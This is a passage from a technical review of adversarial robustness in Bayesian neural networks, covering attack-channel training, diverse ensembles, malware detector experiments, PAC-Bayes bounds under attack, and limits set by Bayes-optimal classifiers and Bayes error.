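Arce and colleagues tested small convolutional BNNs on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 2, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.07. Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true label, so lower is better.

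| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one-step PGD | Accuracy, 50-step PGD | Log-loss, clean | Log-loss, 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixed channel | 97% | 86% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned channel | 96% | 81% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
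| Correction, online | 89% | 83% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Correction, offline | 87% | 80% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |

The mixed channel applies plain noise 40% of the time and one of three one-step attacks the rest of the time. In the learned channel, a separate network learns to produce damaging perturbations. Half the training images for the learned channel and for the one-step attacks were clean. Training only on attacked images reduced accuracy on clean images to 84% for one-step attacks and 59% for the learned channel.

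The undefended BNN also averages over a posterior but scored only 6%, so averaging alone gives almost no protection. The improvement comes from training on attacks. Arce and colleagues also credit the channel's randomness, because one-step attacks plus noise did far better than adversarial training. But their adversarial training baseline also used one-step attacks, not the multi-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues recommend. It may also have been badly tuned, since on a housing dataset its error under attack was larger than with no defence. Every model was a BNN, so the test can't show whether averaging adds anything to attack training.

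Correction looks best under 50-step PGD, but its probabilities are poor. Even on clean images, both versions have a higher log-loss than the 2.30 that a classifier would get by giving every digit a probability of 10%. Arce and colleagues attribute the drop in clean accuracy to predictions that are too smooth, but a log-loss of 10 requires very confident errors. Correction also took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for normal prediction. Its accuracy barely falls when PGD goes from one step to 50, so it is worth checking whether the attack differentiates through the correction step.

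The tests also included an attack that only raises entropy and a combined attack based on the two-stage method of Feng and colleagues. Under the combined attack, the mixed channel kept 87% accuracy and the undefended BNN kept 53%. This test is less demanding than the original method because its second stage raises the entropy of attacked digits, whereas the original lowers it to hide the error.

Training with a channel also worked for regression. On the wine-quality data, 50-step PGD raised the typical error of an undefended BNN from 0.75 to 15.19, but raised that of a BNN trained with the learned channel only from 0.79 to 0.90.

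### Where the channel comes from

Specifying a channel requires assumptions about what attackers want. Game theory is the standard way to analyse this, but its usual solutions assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Ríos Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, argue that this assumption is unrealistic in security and instead have the defender place probability distributions on the attacker's aims and beliefs. Computing the attacker's best move for each draw from these distributions gives a distribution over attacks, which can serve as a channel.

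For example, suppose an attack costs the attacker 2, and the defender thinks the gain from a wrong label is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 5. The gain exceeds the cost with probability 0.6, so the channel leaves the input unchanged 40% of the time. The mixed channel above has the same form, but its proportions were chosen rather than derived from an attacker's goals.

Treating the learner and the attacker symmetrically can leave the model without a consistent joint distribution. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, alternate between two random draws. The learner draws weights with probability proportional to $e^{-L}p(w)$, where $L$ is the loss on the current attacked data, and the attacker draws new data with probability proportional to $e^{+L-\alpha c}$, where $c$ is the cost of the changes and $\alpha$ its weight. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution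 of weights and data has both of these as its conditional distributions, because the learner's rule requires it to contain the factor $e^{-L}$ and the attacker's requires $e^{+L}$. The procedure may still produce robust networks, but their weights aren't samples from a posterior. A channel avoids the contradiction because it specifies only the attacker's behaviour, and the distribution over weights follows from that.

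### Diverse networks and information gain

Mean-field inference settles around one solution, so its sampled networks tend to share their weak spots. Doan and colleagues instead train ten networks together with Stein variational gradient descent, which lowers their losses while pushing their weights apart. They add a penalty based on mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[-\log p(y\mid x_{\mathrm{adv}},w)\big]+\beta\,\big|I(y;w\mid x)-I(y;w\mid x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big|.$$

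The penalty, called an information-gain objective, trains the networks to disagree as much about an attacked image as about the original. A detector needs the amount of disagreement to differ between the two. If training succeeded completely, the mutual information could no longer be used to tell an attacked image from its original. Making all ten networks identical would also satisfy the penalty, so the method has to push them apart.

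Doan and colleagues justify the penalty by a bound on the difference between the error rates on clean and attacked images:

$$|R_{\mathrm{adv}}-R|\;\le\;1-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-C-\beta|\Delta I|}\big],$$

where $C$ is the cross-entropy between a network's predictions on the clean and the attacked image, averaged over networks, and $\Delta I$ is the difference in mutual information. Their proof first derives the bound without $\Delta I$. Adding that term can only make the right-hand side larger, so the theorem gives no reason to include it. The bound is also loose. With two classes and an unchanged prediction of 0.9, it allows a difference of 0.28 when the true difference is 0.

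The experiments are better evidence. On STL-10, under an attack with averaged gradients, the results in per cent were:

| Training on attacks with | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field inference (Adv-BNN) | 59.9 | 31.4 | 9.1 |
| Ten diverse networks | 63.6 | 36.6 | 19.4 |
| Ten diverse networks and the penalty | 64.3 | 48.2 | 27.3 |

Both changes help in this test, but the method still relies heavily on averaging. At a budget of 0.015, attacks on any one of the ten networks reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, while the other networks still recognised most of the same images. The average of all ten kept 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A single adversarially trained network kept 58.3% there, so each of the ten is much weaker on its own, even though they trained on attacks against the group.

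This makes the way an attacker combines the gradients especially important. Doan and colleagues use the plain mean of the networks' gradients, which can point in the wrong direction when the networks fail in different places, as in the earlier example with three networks. They found that 100 steps worked no better than 20, and that an attack without gradients was weaker. Those checks make a complete failure of the attack less likely, but they don't replace an attack on the loss of the averaged prediction. A comparison with ten adversarially trained networks that don't repel each other would also show whether the Bayesian method adds anything to an ordinary ensemble.

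### Malware detection

Malware detection provides the clearest comparison between averaging and training on attacks. *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the diverse networks to Windows programs, without the information-gain penalty. Realistic attacks are slow to generate during training because they must change a program without breaking it, so the paper instead attacks the 2,381 numerical features that the detector computes from each program. Every working modified program has a corresponding set of features, so a detector that resists every feature change within the budget also resists every program change that stays within it. The converse isn't true, since many feature changes match no working program.

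They then tested four detectors on two sets of real modified malware. One set contained 7,137 programs with 100,000 meaningless bytes added, and the other contained 1,001 programs that a stronger attack had modified. The table gives the share of each set that each detector caught.

| Detector | Added bytes | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| BNN | 72.5% | 83.1% |
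| Single network trained on attacks | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| BNN trained on attacks | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Training on attacks helps more than averaging does. Alone, it adds 23 and 17 points, compared with 3 and 8 for averaging alone. Once the detector has trained on attacks, averaging adds another 7 or 8 points and removes nearly all the remaining misses.

These programs were not modified to evade the BNN, however. Doan and colleagues also attacked each detector's own features, using a dataset of 20 million programs. Of the two detectors trained on attacks, the BNN caught 90.5% of the modified malware at a budget of 0.05 and the single network caught 89.9%. At 0.1 the BNN led by 62.9% to 47.7%, and at 0.3 both were below 25%. The attack on the BNN again averaged gradients, so part of the BNN's lead may come from the attack. These figures also count only the malware caught, and a detector can raise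 that number by flagging more harmless programs. On unmodified programs, the BNNs caught more malware than the single networks at the same low rate of false alarms.

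## PAC-Bayes bounds on error under attack

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error on all future inputs from the same source, whereas a certificate for a BNN covers one input at a time and robust accuracy describes one test set. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The bound can be computed from the training data, and with a suitable definition of error it can also cover attacks.

### The basic bound

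Choose a distribution $P$ over models before looking at the $m$ training examples, then look at them and choose any distribution $Q$. Let $r(h)$ be the training error of model $h$ and $R(h)$ its error on new inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample, the following holds for every $Q$ at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R(h)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}r(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

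People call $P$ the prior and $Q$ the posterior, but $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule, and $P$ need not be correct. A badly chosen $P$ makes the divergence large and the bound weak, but the bound still holds. The theorem does assume that the training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs.

The proof starts with a single fixed model, for which a large gap between $r$ and $R$ is improbable. Let $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)$ be the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. Over random training samples, $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}$ averages at most $m+1$. Averaging over $P$ doesn't change this, because $P$ doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ is then below $(m+1)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ costs the divergence between them, since any function $\phi$ of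 the model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,\phi\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P\,e^{\phi}.$$

Setting $\phi=m\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)$ gives a bound on $\mathrm{kl}$, and a standard inequality turns it into the simpler square-root form.

Bayesian learning is one way to choose $Q$, since the variational inference objective similarly trades off fit against divergence from the prior.

### Worst-case error

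The theorem applies to any error that lies between 0 and 1 for each model and example. We can set this error to 1 if any perturbation within the budget makes the model misclassify the example, and to 0 otherwise. The same formula then bounds the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy.

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, the divergence is 5,000 nats, the confidence is 95%, and the robust training error is 0.10. The bound is

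$$0.10+\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000+14}{120{,}000}}=0.10+0.204\approx 0.30.$$

The $\mathrm{kl}$ form is slightly tighter and gives 0.26. Gaussian distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the same variances have a divergence of 5,000 nats if their means differ by one standard deviation in each of 10,000 weights. With 100,000 such weights, the divergence is 50,000 nats and the bound rises to 0.75, so a low bound for a large network requires $Q$ to be close to $P$ in most weights.

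This bound applies to a system that draws one model from $Q$ for each input, even if the attacker sees the model first. If the system takes a majority vote instead, its error can be up to twice the models' average error, because a vote is wrong only when at least half of the models are wrong. The bound therefore guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 0.61, although voting usually reduces errors in practice.

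The robust training error of 0.10 is the hardest quantity to obtain, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. If the formula uses the error measured with PGD, it bounds only how often the same attack will succeed on new inputs. A worst-case guarantee requires an upper bound on the robust training error, such as one computed by interval propagation.

Randomised smoothing can also provide such a limit. A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and combines the predictions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies receive the right label, at least 78% will still receive it after any $L_2$ change of 0.25. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) combine smoothing with PAC-Bayes in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* and obtain bounds below 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for $L_2$ attacks. In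 a related workshop paper, *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, they explain that bounds that are informative on clean data often become vacuous under attack because the training error rises.

### Averaging over random perturbations

In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) study weighted votes between two classes. Finding the worst perturbation for these votes is intractable, so they draw perturbations at random from a distribution chosen for each example. Their averaged risk is the probability that one draw makes the vote wrong, and their averaged-max risk is the probability that at least one of $n$ draws does.

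If 1% of the draws fool the vote on some image, that image contributes 0.01 to the averaged risk, 0.63 to the averaged-max risk with 100 draws, and 1 to the worst-case risk. Neither relaxed risk can exceed the worst-case risk, so an upper bound on either doesn't bound the worst case.

With plain noise the difference could be very large, since random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. Viallard and colleagues therefore run PGD on each image, then add small uniform noise to the result to make 100 perturbed copies. The theorem requires the distribution of perturbations to be independent of $Q$, so PGD attacks the vote weighted by $P$ rather than the final classifier.

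The bound on the averaged risk has the same form as the basic bound, and is doubled for the vote. The bound depends on the number of original images. Adding copies doesn't tighten it, because copies of the same image aren't independent.

The bound on the averaged-max risk evaluates each voter on the draw that is worst for that voter. Like the bounds from weight boxes, it does not improve when voters fail in different places. An alternative version uses the draw that is worst for the whole vote, but adds a penalty if different draws are worst for different voters. Such differences weaken the guarantee here, although the Bayesian argument for averaging counts them as protection.

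Viallard and colleagues tested the bounds on votes of decision trees smooth enough to train by gradient descent. They used about 7,000 images to train the trees and choose $P$, and another 5,000 to choose $Q$ by minimising the bound. The bound remains valid because $P$ doesn't depend on the images used to compute it. The table shows results for telling ones from sevens with an $L_2$ budget of 1, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.036. The trees output only −1 or +1. The last two columns are for separate models trained to minimise an averaged-max bound.

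| Training images | Error under PGD | Averaged risk | Bound | Averaged-max risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.684 |
| With uniform noise | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.454 |
| Attacked by PGD, plus noise | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.137 |

A guarantee of 6.5% for an actual risk of 2.1% is usable, though telling ones from sevens is an easy task. When the trees could output any value between −1 and +1, the version of the bound with the penalty exceeded 1 for every attack.

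In the first row, the averaged risk is higher than the error under PGD, so either PGD missed some damaging perturbations and didn't find the worst case, or the added noise took some images slightly past the budget. Viallard and colleagues say that their bounds also give guarantees for the worst case, because the error under PGD was below the bounds in their tests. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error under PGD will always be below them.

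### A robust posterior for linear regression

In linear regression, the worst case has an exact formula, which *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* uses to define a posterior. If the prediction is $w^\top x$, moving the input by $v$ changes it by $w^\top v$. With an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, this change is at most $\epsilon\|w\|$, which the attacker achieves by moving along $w$ in the direction that increases the error. Hence

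$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\epsilon}\big(y-w^\top(x+v)\big)^2=\big(|y-w^\top x|+\epsilon\|w\|\big)^2.$$

With a residual of 0.5, a weight norm of 2 and a budget of 0.1, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

The robust posterior uses this worst-case error in place of the ordinary squared error:

$$q_\epsilon(w)\;\propto\;p(w)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i-w^\top x_i|+\epsilon\|w\|\big)^2\Big),$$

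where $p(w)$ is a Gaussian prior and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. When $\epsilon=0$ this is the ordinary posterior. Expanding the square produces a term $\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$ for each example, which has the same effect as a narrower prior. It also produces a term $2\epsilon\|w\|\,|y_i-w^\top x_i|$, which penalises large weights more where the fit is poor. This second term makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so the experiments sample it with HMC. In logistic regression and similar models the worst perturbation also lies along $w$, so it is enough to compare the two directions.

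The bounds cover both the ordinary and the robust posterior, on clean and on attacked inputs, which makes four cases. A further theorem allows the attacker's budget to differ from the one used in training. Squared error has no upper limit, so the basic bound doesn't apply. The proofs instead assume that the true relationship is linear with Gaussian noise, and obtain bounds of the form

$$\text{terms from the training data}+\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}.$$

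Here $c$ and $s^2$ depend on the variances of the prior, the inputs and the noise, and $s^2$ also depends on the length of the true weight vector, which is unknown for real data. The last term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. With the settings of the paper's synthetic test and inputs whose squared length averages 1, it is about 3.2 for clean inputs and 7.6 for attacks of size 0.1. On the same scale, the true weights have an expected loss of 0.5 on clean inputs. The paper acknowledges that the bounds may appear conservative.

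For the ordinary posterior under attack there is an additional term,

$$\frac{d\,\epsilon^2\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2-2n\epsilon^2\sigma_0^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance. With the same settings, it tends to infinity as $n$ approaches 556, and the formula is invalid for larger training sets, though the theorem doesn't state this condition. The bound for the robust posterior has no such term when the attacker uses the training budget.

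The experiments on real data used seven regression datasets, with a budget of 0.1 for both training and attack. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) for four of them.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.159 | 1.173 | 1.254 | 1.218 |
| California housing | 1.119 | 1.127 | 1.191 | 1.177 |
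| Wine quality | 1.234 | 1.232 | 1.270 | 1.263 |
| Air foil | 1.166 | 1.169 | 1.219 | 1.218 |

The robust posterior did better than the ordinary one under attack on all seven datasets, but the largest gain was 0.036, and some gains were smaller than the variation between runs. On clean inputs, the ordinary posterior did better on five of the seven. The bounds may not apply to these experiments, because with standardised features and the prior variance of $1/d$ used here, they require a noise variance above 1 for clean inputs and above about 2 for attacked ones.

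### Weight-norm bounds for deep networks

PAC-Bayes can also bound the error of a single network. In a 2017 method by Neyshabur and others, $Q$ is the trained weights plus Gaussian noise, which is used only in the proof. Suppose that, at least half the time, the noise changes no output by more than a quarter of some margin $\gamma$. The network's error is then at most the share of training examples on which the right class leads by less than $\gamma$, plus a term that grows with the divergence. If the network tolerates more noise, $Q$ can be wider, which lowers the divergence. This tolerance depends on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, because each layer can amplify the effect of noise in earlier ones.

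Attacks complicate the argument because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Farnia, Zhang and Tse dealt with this in 2018 by assuming that the loss gradient has length at least $\kappa$ at every relevant input. Their bounds contain the ratio $\epsilon/\kappa$, so they grow without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero. The assumption is least plausible for networks that fit the data well, since training pushes their loss gradients towards zero. The bounds also cover only particular attacks, such as a one-step gradient attack.

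Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the assumption. If the margins of two networks differ by at most 1 at every input within the attacker's reach, their lowest margins there also differ by at most 1, even when the two minima are at different inputs. The proof therefore doesn't need to follow how the worst perturbation moves. For a network with $d$ layers, at most $h$ units per layer and inputs of length at most $B$, the robust error exceeds the robust margin error on the training set by at most a constant times

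$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi+\ln(dm/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}},\qquad \Phi=(\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_d)^2\left(\frac{f_1}{\lambda_1^2}+\cdots+\frac{f_d}{\lambda_d^2}\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$ and $f_i$ is the sum of its squared weights.

For example, a network could have three layers of 512 units, spectral norms of 2, and a ratio of 10 in each term of the sum. With $B=10$, $\epsilon=1$, $\gamma=10$ and 60,000 examples, the expression is about 36, even without the constant. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Bringing the expression down to 1 would take about 79 million examples.

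The attack budget contributes little to this number. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero lowers it by only 9%. Yet Xiao and colleagues cite a gap of up to 50 percentage points between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images, while the gap on clean images is small. They suggest that differences in $\Phi$, which depends on the trained weights, may explain this. That is possible, but a bound so far above the real error is weak evidence about what causes that error.

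Later papers use such bounds mainly to design training penalties. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) bounds the robust error of the class on which the network does worst, and derives a penalty meant to help that class. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) allows the noise in different weights to be correlated. Its bound contains the term $-\sum_l\ln\det\mathbf{R}_l$, where $\mathbf{R}_l$ is the correlation matrix for layer $l$. This term is 0 for independent weights and 1.66 for two weights with a correlation of 0.9. The other correlation terms are also smallest under independence. The proof allows any choice of $Q$, including independent noise, so allowing correlations doesn't by itself tighten the bound.

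It still led Jin and colleagues to a useful penalty. They estimate the correlations with a Laplace approximation and penalise a simplified version computed from the last layer's inputs. The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Penalty weight | Clean | PGD, training images | PGD, test images | Gap | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
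| 0 | 82.41 | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 83.22 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.65 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 48.3 |
| 0.3 | 82.89 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 46.5 |

A small penalty improves accuracy under AutoAttack by just over one percentage point. The largest penalty shown gives the smallest gap between training and test images but also the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean a more robust network. On a larger network trained with TRADES-AWP, adding the penalty lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%.

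*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The attacker can change each node's features by up to $\epsilon$ and rewire the edges in any way. The paper's bound replaces the factor $h\ln(dh)$ with the number of classes $K$. For a network with $d = 3$ layers of $h = 512$ units and $K = 10$ classes, the factor falls from about 3,760 to 10, which would make the square root about 19 times smaller.

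The argument is that a network with $K$ outputs responds to changes in a layer's weights along at most $K$ directions, so the noise can be large in all the others. This is true only for very small changes. If the output is $w_2w_1x$ and the weights change by $u_1$ and $u_2$, the output also changes by $u_1u_2x$, which the proof leaves out. The $K$ directions also differ between graphs, but the same noise distribution has to work for every graph. The smaller factor therefore needs further argument to support a guarantee. Liang and colleagues compute no numerical bounds, and allowing arbitrary rewiring could already make the robust training error very high.

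## Vulnerability that remains when the model is certain

A Bayesian defence addresses only the vulnerability that comes from not knowing which model is right. Suppose we know the true distribution of inputs and labels exactly. The best classifier for ordinary inputs, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, then gives each input its most probable class. There is only one model, with no others to average over, so the mutual information is zero at every input. If an attack still changes the label, epistemic uncertainty can't be the reason.

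### Two Gaussian classes

Let two equally common classes be Gaussian, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and means a distance $D$ apart. The optimal boundary is the plane halfway between the means. A typical point of either class is $D/2$ from this plane, give or take $\sigma$. Under an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the robust accuracy of the optimal classifier is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D/2-\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

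With $D=10$ and $\sigma=1$, the classifier mislabels about 3 clean inputs in ten million. Its robust accuracy is 99.87% at a budget of 2 and 50% at a budget of 5. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) proves a version of this result and illustrates it with two noisy face images of 49,152 pixel values each.

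However, $D/2$ can still be a tiny change to an image. Suppose the class means differ by 0.01 in each of the 49,152 values, and the noise on each value has standard deviation 0.1. The means are $0.01\times\sqrt{49{,}152}=2.2$ apart, or 22 standard deviations, so the optimal classifier almost never makes a mistake on clean images. But an attacker who changes every value by 0.006, about one and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image, moves the image 1.33 towards the other class. The classifier then assigns about 99% of images to the wrong class, usually with near certainty. By the rule of thumb that Richardson and Weiss use for faces, changes with a mean length below 1.5 are almost invisible. The mutual information is zero and the total entropy is usually close to zero, so neither would reveal the attack.

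### A fragile optimum

The optimal boundary can be even closer to the data if one class varies much less than the other. Suppose a classifier has a single measurement $t$, with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 0.01 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. The two densities are equal where

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.01}=\frac{t^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.01^2}-\frac{1}{1^2}\right),$$

which gives $t=\pm0.030$. The optimal classifier therefore chooses class 1 between −0.030 and 0.030 and class 2 everywhere else. It is 98.7% accurate, but an attacker who moves a class-1 input from 0 to 0.05 makes it choose class 2 with a probability of 0.9996.

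Richardson and Weiss prove more generally that if one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other class varies in every direction, almost every point of the first class is arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary.

Whether the shifted input is an adversarial example depends on the definition. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) compares the prediction with the true label at the shifted input. By that definition, an optimal classifier can have adversarial examples only where data never occur, so it has none if the data cover the whole input space. In the example, an input at 0.05 is more likely to come from class 2. But if class 1 is malware, a malicious program that the attacker has altered is still malicious. Richardson and Weiss count any change of prediction as a success for the attacker, which is closer to what matters in practice.

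A small loss of clean accuracy can make a fragile optimum much more robust. For a budget of 0.05, the best boundary is at $\pm0.080$:

| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.030, best on clean inputs | 98.7% | 46.8% |
| ±0.080, best under attack | 96.8% | 94.7% |

Here the boundary moves by exactly the attacker's budget. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that for two classes the boundary of a robust classifier lies within a constant times $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the optimal one, depending on how regular the optimal boundary is. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) likewise finds the two boundaries close together in many examples. Nothing in ordinary Bayesian learning causes this shift, however, and more clean data would only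 make the model more certain that the boundary is at 0.030.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines excess risk as the error rate under attack minus the error rate of the optimal classifier on clean inputs. Up to constant factors, this equals the classifier's extra error on clean inputs plus the probability that an input lies within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary. Learning the distribution removes only the first term. For the boundary at 0.030, the second term is 53%.

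### Fifteen datasets with a known optimum

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Richardson and Weiss built image datasets with known distributions. They fitted a separate density to each class, such as smiling and not smiling, using celebrity face photographs and MNIST digits. Each density is a mixture of Gaussians that vary widely in a few directions (10 for faces, 6 for digits) and very little in all the others, so the mixture approximates a curved surface with nearly flat patches. They drew new training and test images from these densities. The images are slightly blurred but realistic, and comparing the two classes' densities at an image gives its optimal label.

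They made 12 face datasets and 3 digit datasets, each in two versions. In the symmetric version, every patch has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the directions off the patch. They prove that as this standard deviation goes to zero, the optimal classifier resists almost every perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between patches of different classes. The asymmetric version adds one broad Gaussian per class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. For classifying faces as male or female, successful attacks on the optimal classifier had an average $L_2$ length of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one.

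They then trained convolutional networks on the symmetric datasets, where the optimum is robust. All 15 networks were accurate and vulnerable. Adding layers, filters or training images, up to a million of them, didn't help. They also trained support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. On the smiling task, the average successful attack had these lengths:

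| Classifier | Average $L_2$ length |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| SVM with a distance-based kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

Adversarial training with TRADES made a network robust at only one setting, which cost it a lot of accuracy.

The kernel SVM is the most informative comparison for the Bayesian account. Its score is a weighted sum of kernel values, like the mean of a Gaussian process, but it has no posterior and provides no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its robustness must therefore come from the kernel and the wide margin. The ranking was the same on real photographs, including pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, although the kernel SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network there.

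These lengths come from attacks, so shorter perturbations might also work. A theorem supports the figure for the optimal classifier, but the kernel SVM's figure has no comparable support. The SVM's score is nearly flat far from the training images, which can cause a gradient attack to miss shorter perturbations.

### Limits from overlapping classes

When classes overlap, even the optimal classifier makes mistakes, at a rate called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, use this error to derive an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier.

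A robust classifier must give the same label to everything within the perturbation budget of an input, so Zhang and Sun replace each point with a region. Suppose class 0 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class 1 from 1 to 2. The classes meet only at 1, so the Bayes error is zero. If we spread each point evenly over 0.1 on either side, 2.5% of each class crosses 1, and the Bayes error rises to 2.5%. Spreading cannot lower the Bayes error, because it mixes the densities of neighbouring points.

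The robust error is higher than this because an attacker picks the worst point in the region rather than a random one. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can push 10% of the data across the boundary. Zhang and Sun therefore also count every point within the attacker's budget of the boundary as an error, and in this example their formula correctly gives 10%.

The formula isn't a valid limit in general, though. Suppose all of class 0 lies at 0 and all of class 1 at 0.25, again with a budget of 0.1. The attacker can't move any point across a boundary at 0.125, so perfect robust accuracy is possible. Yet the formula gives an unavoidable error of 25%, because it uses the budget twice, first to spread out the data and then to attack the spread-out data.

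For CIFAR-10 and an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255, the formula gives a limit of 67.49%. Zhang and Sun report that certified accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and they take this slow progress as a sign that the limit is real. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) has since reached 64.43%, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) has reached 65.08%. Both papers use an adversarially trained network as a teacher to train a second network that a verifier can check.

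In tests, networks trained only to resist attacks exceed the supposed limit of 67.49%. AutoAttack failed on 73.26% of images against De Palma's teacher network and on 73.62% against one of the networks that Melis and colleagues trained without a certification term. These results don't refute the limit, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. The true robust accuracy of De Palma's certified network lies between the certified 64.43% and the 70.62% measured under AutoAttack, so it could be above or below the limit.

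The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on an estimate of the density of images in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and Sun get this estimate by placing a bump of probability on each image, so the estimated overlap between classes depends on the width of the bumps. Yang and colleagues found no two training images of different classes closer than 0.212, which is 27 times the budget, so the training images alone imply no limit on robust accuracy below 100%. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of a relabelled set of CIFAR-10 images. That is good evidence for some Bayes error, but their own estimate is only 5.24%. The other 27 points of the unavoidable error come from enlarging the regions under the estimated densities.

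They also consider a stricter definition, under which a classifier can't be robust at any input whose label is even slightly uncertain. Gaussian densities overlap everywhere, so the limit under this definition is zero for the two Gaussian classes above, even though the optimal classifier keeps 99.87% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.

In a second paper, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relax the requirement. A classifier is probabilistically robust at an input if it labels the input correctly and gives a different label to at most a share $\kappa$ of the surrounding region. They prove that the best such classifier always agrees with the majority of its own predictions in the region. The limit on accuracy rises with $\kappa$. For $\kappa=0.1$, they calculate these unavoidable errors, in per cent:

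| Dataset | $L_\infty$ budget | Clean inputs | Probabilistic robustness | Full robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons, 2 dimensions | 0.15 | 8.54 | 10.13 | 14.28 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 3.15 | 8.91 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.24 | 9.21 | 32.51 |

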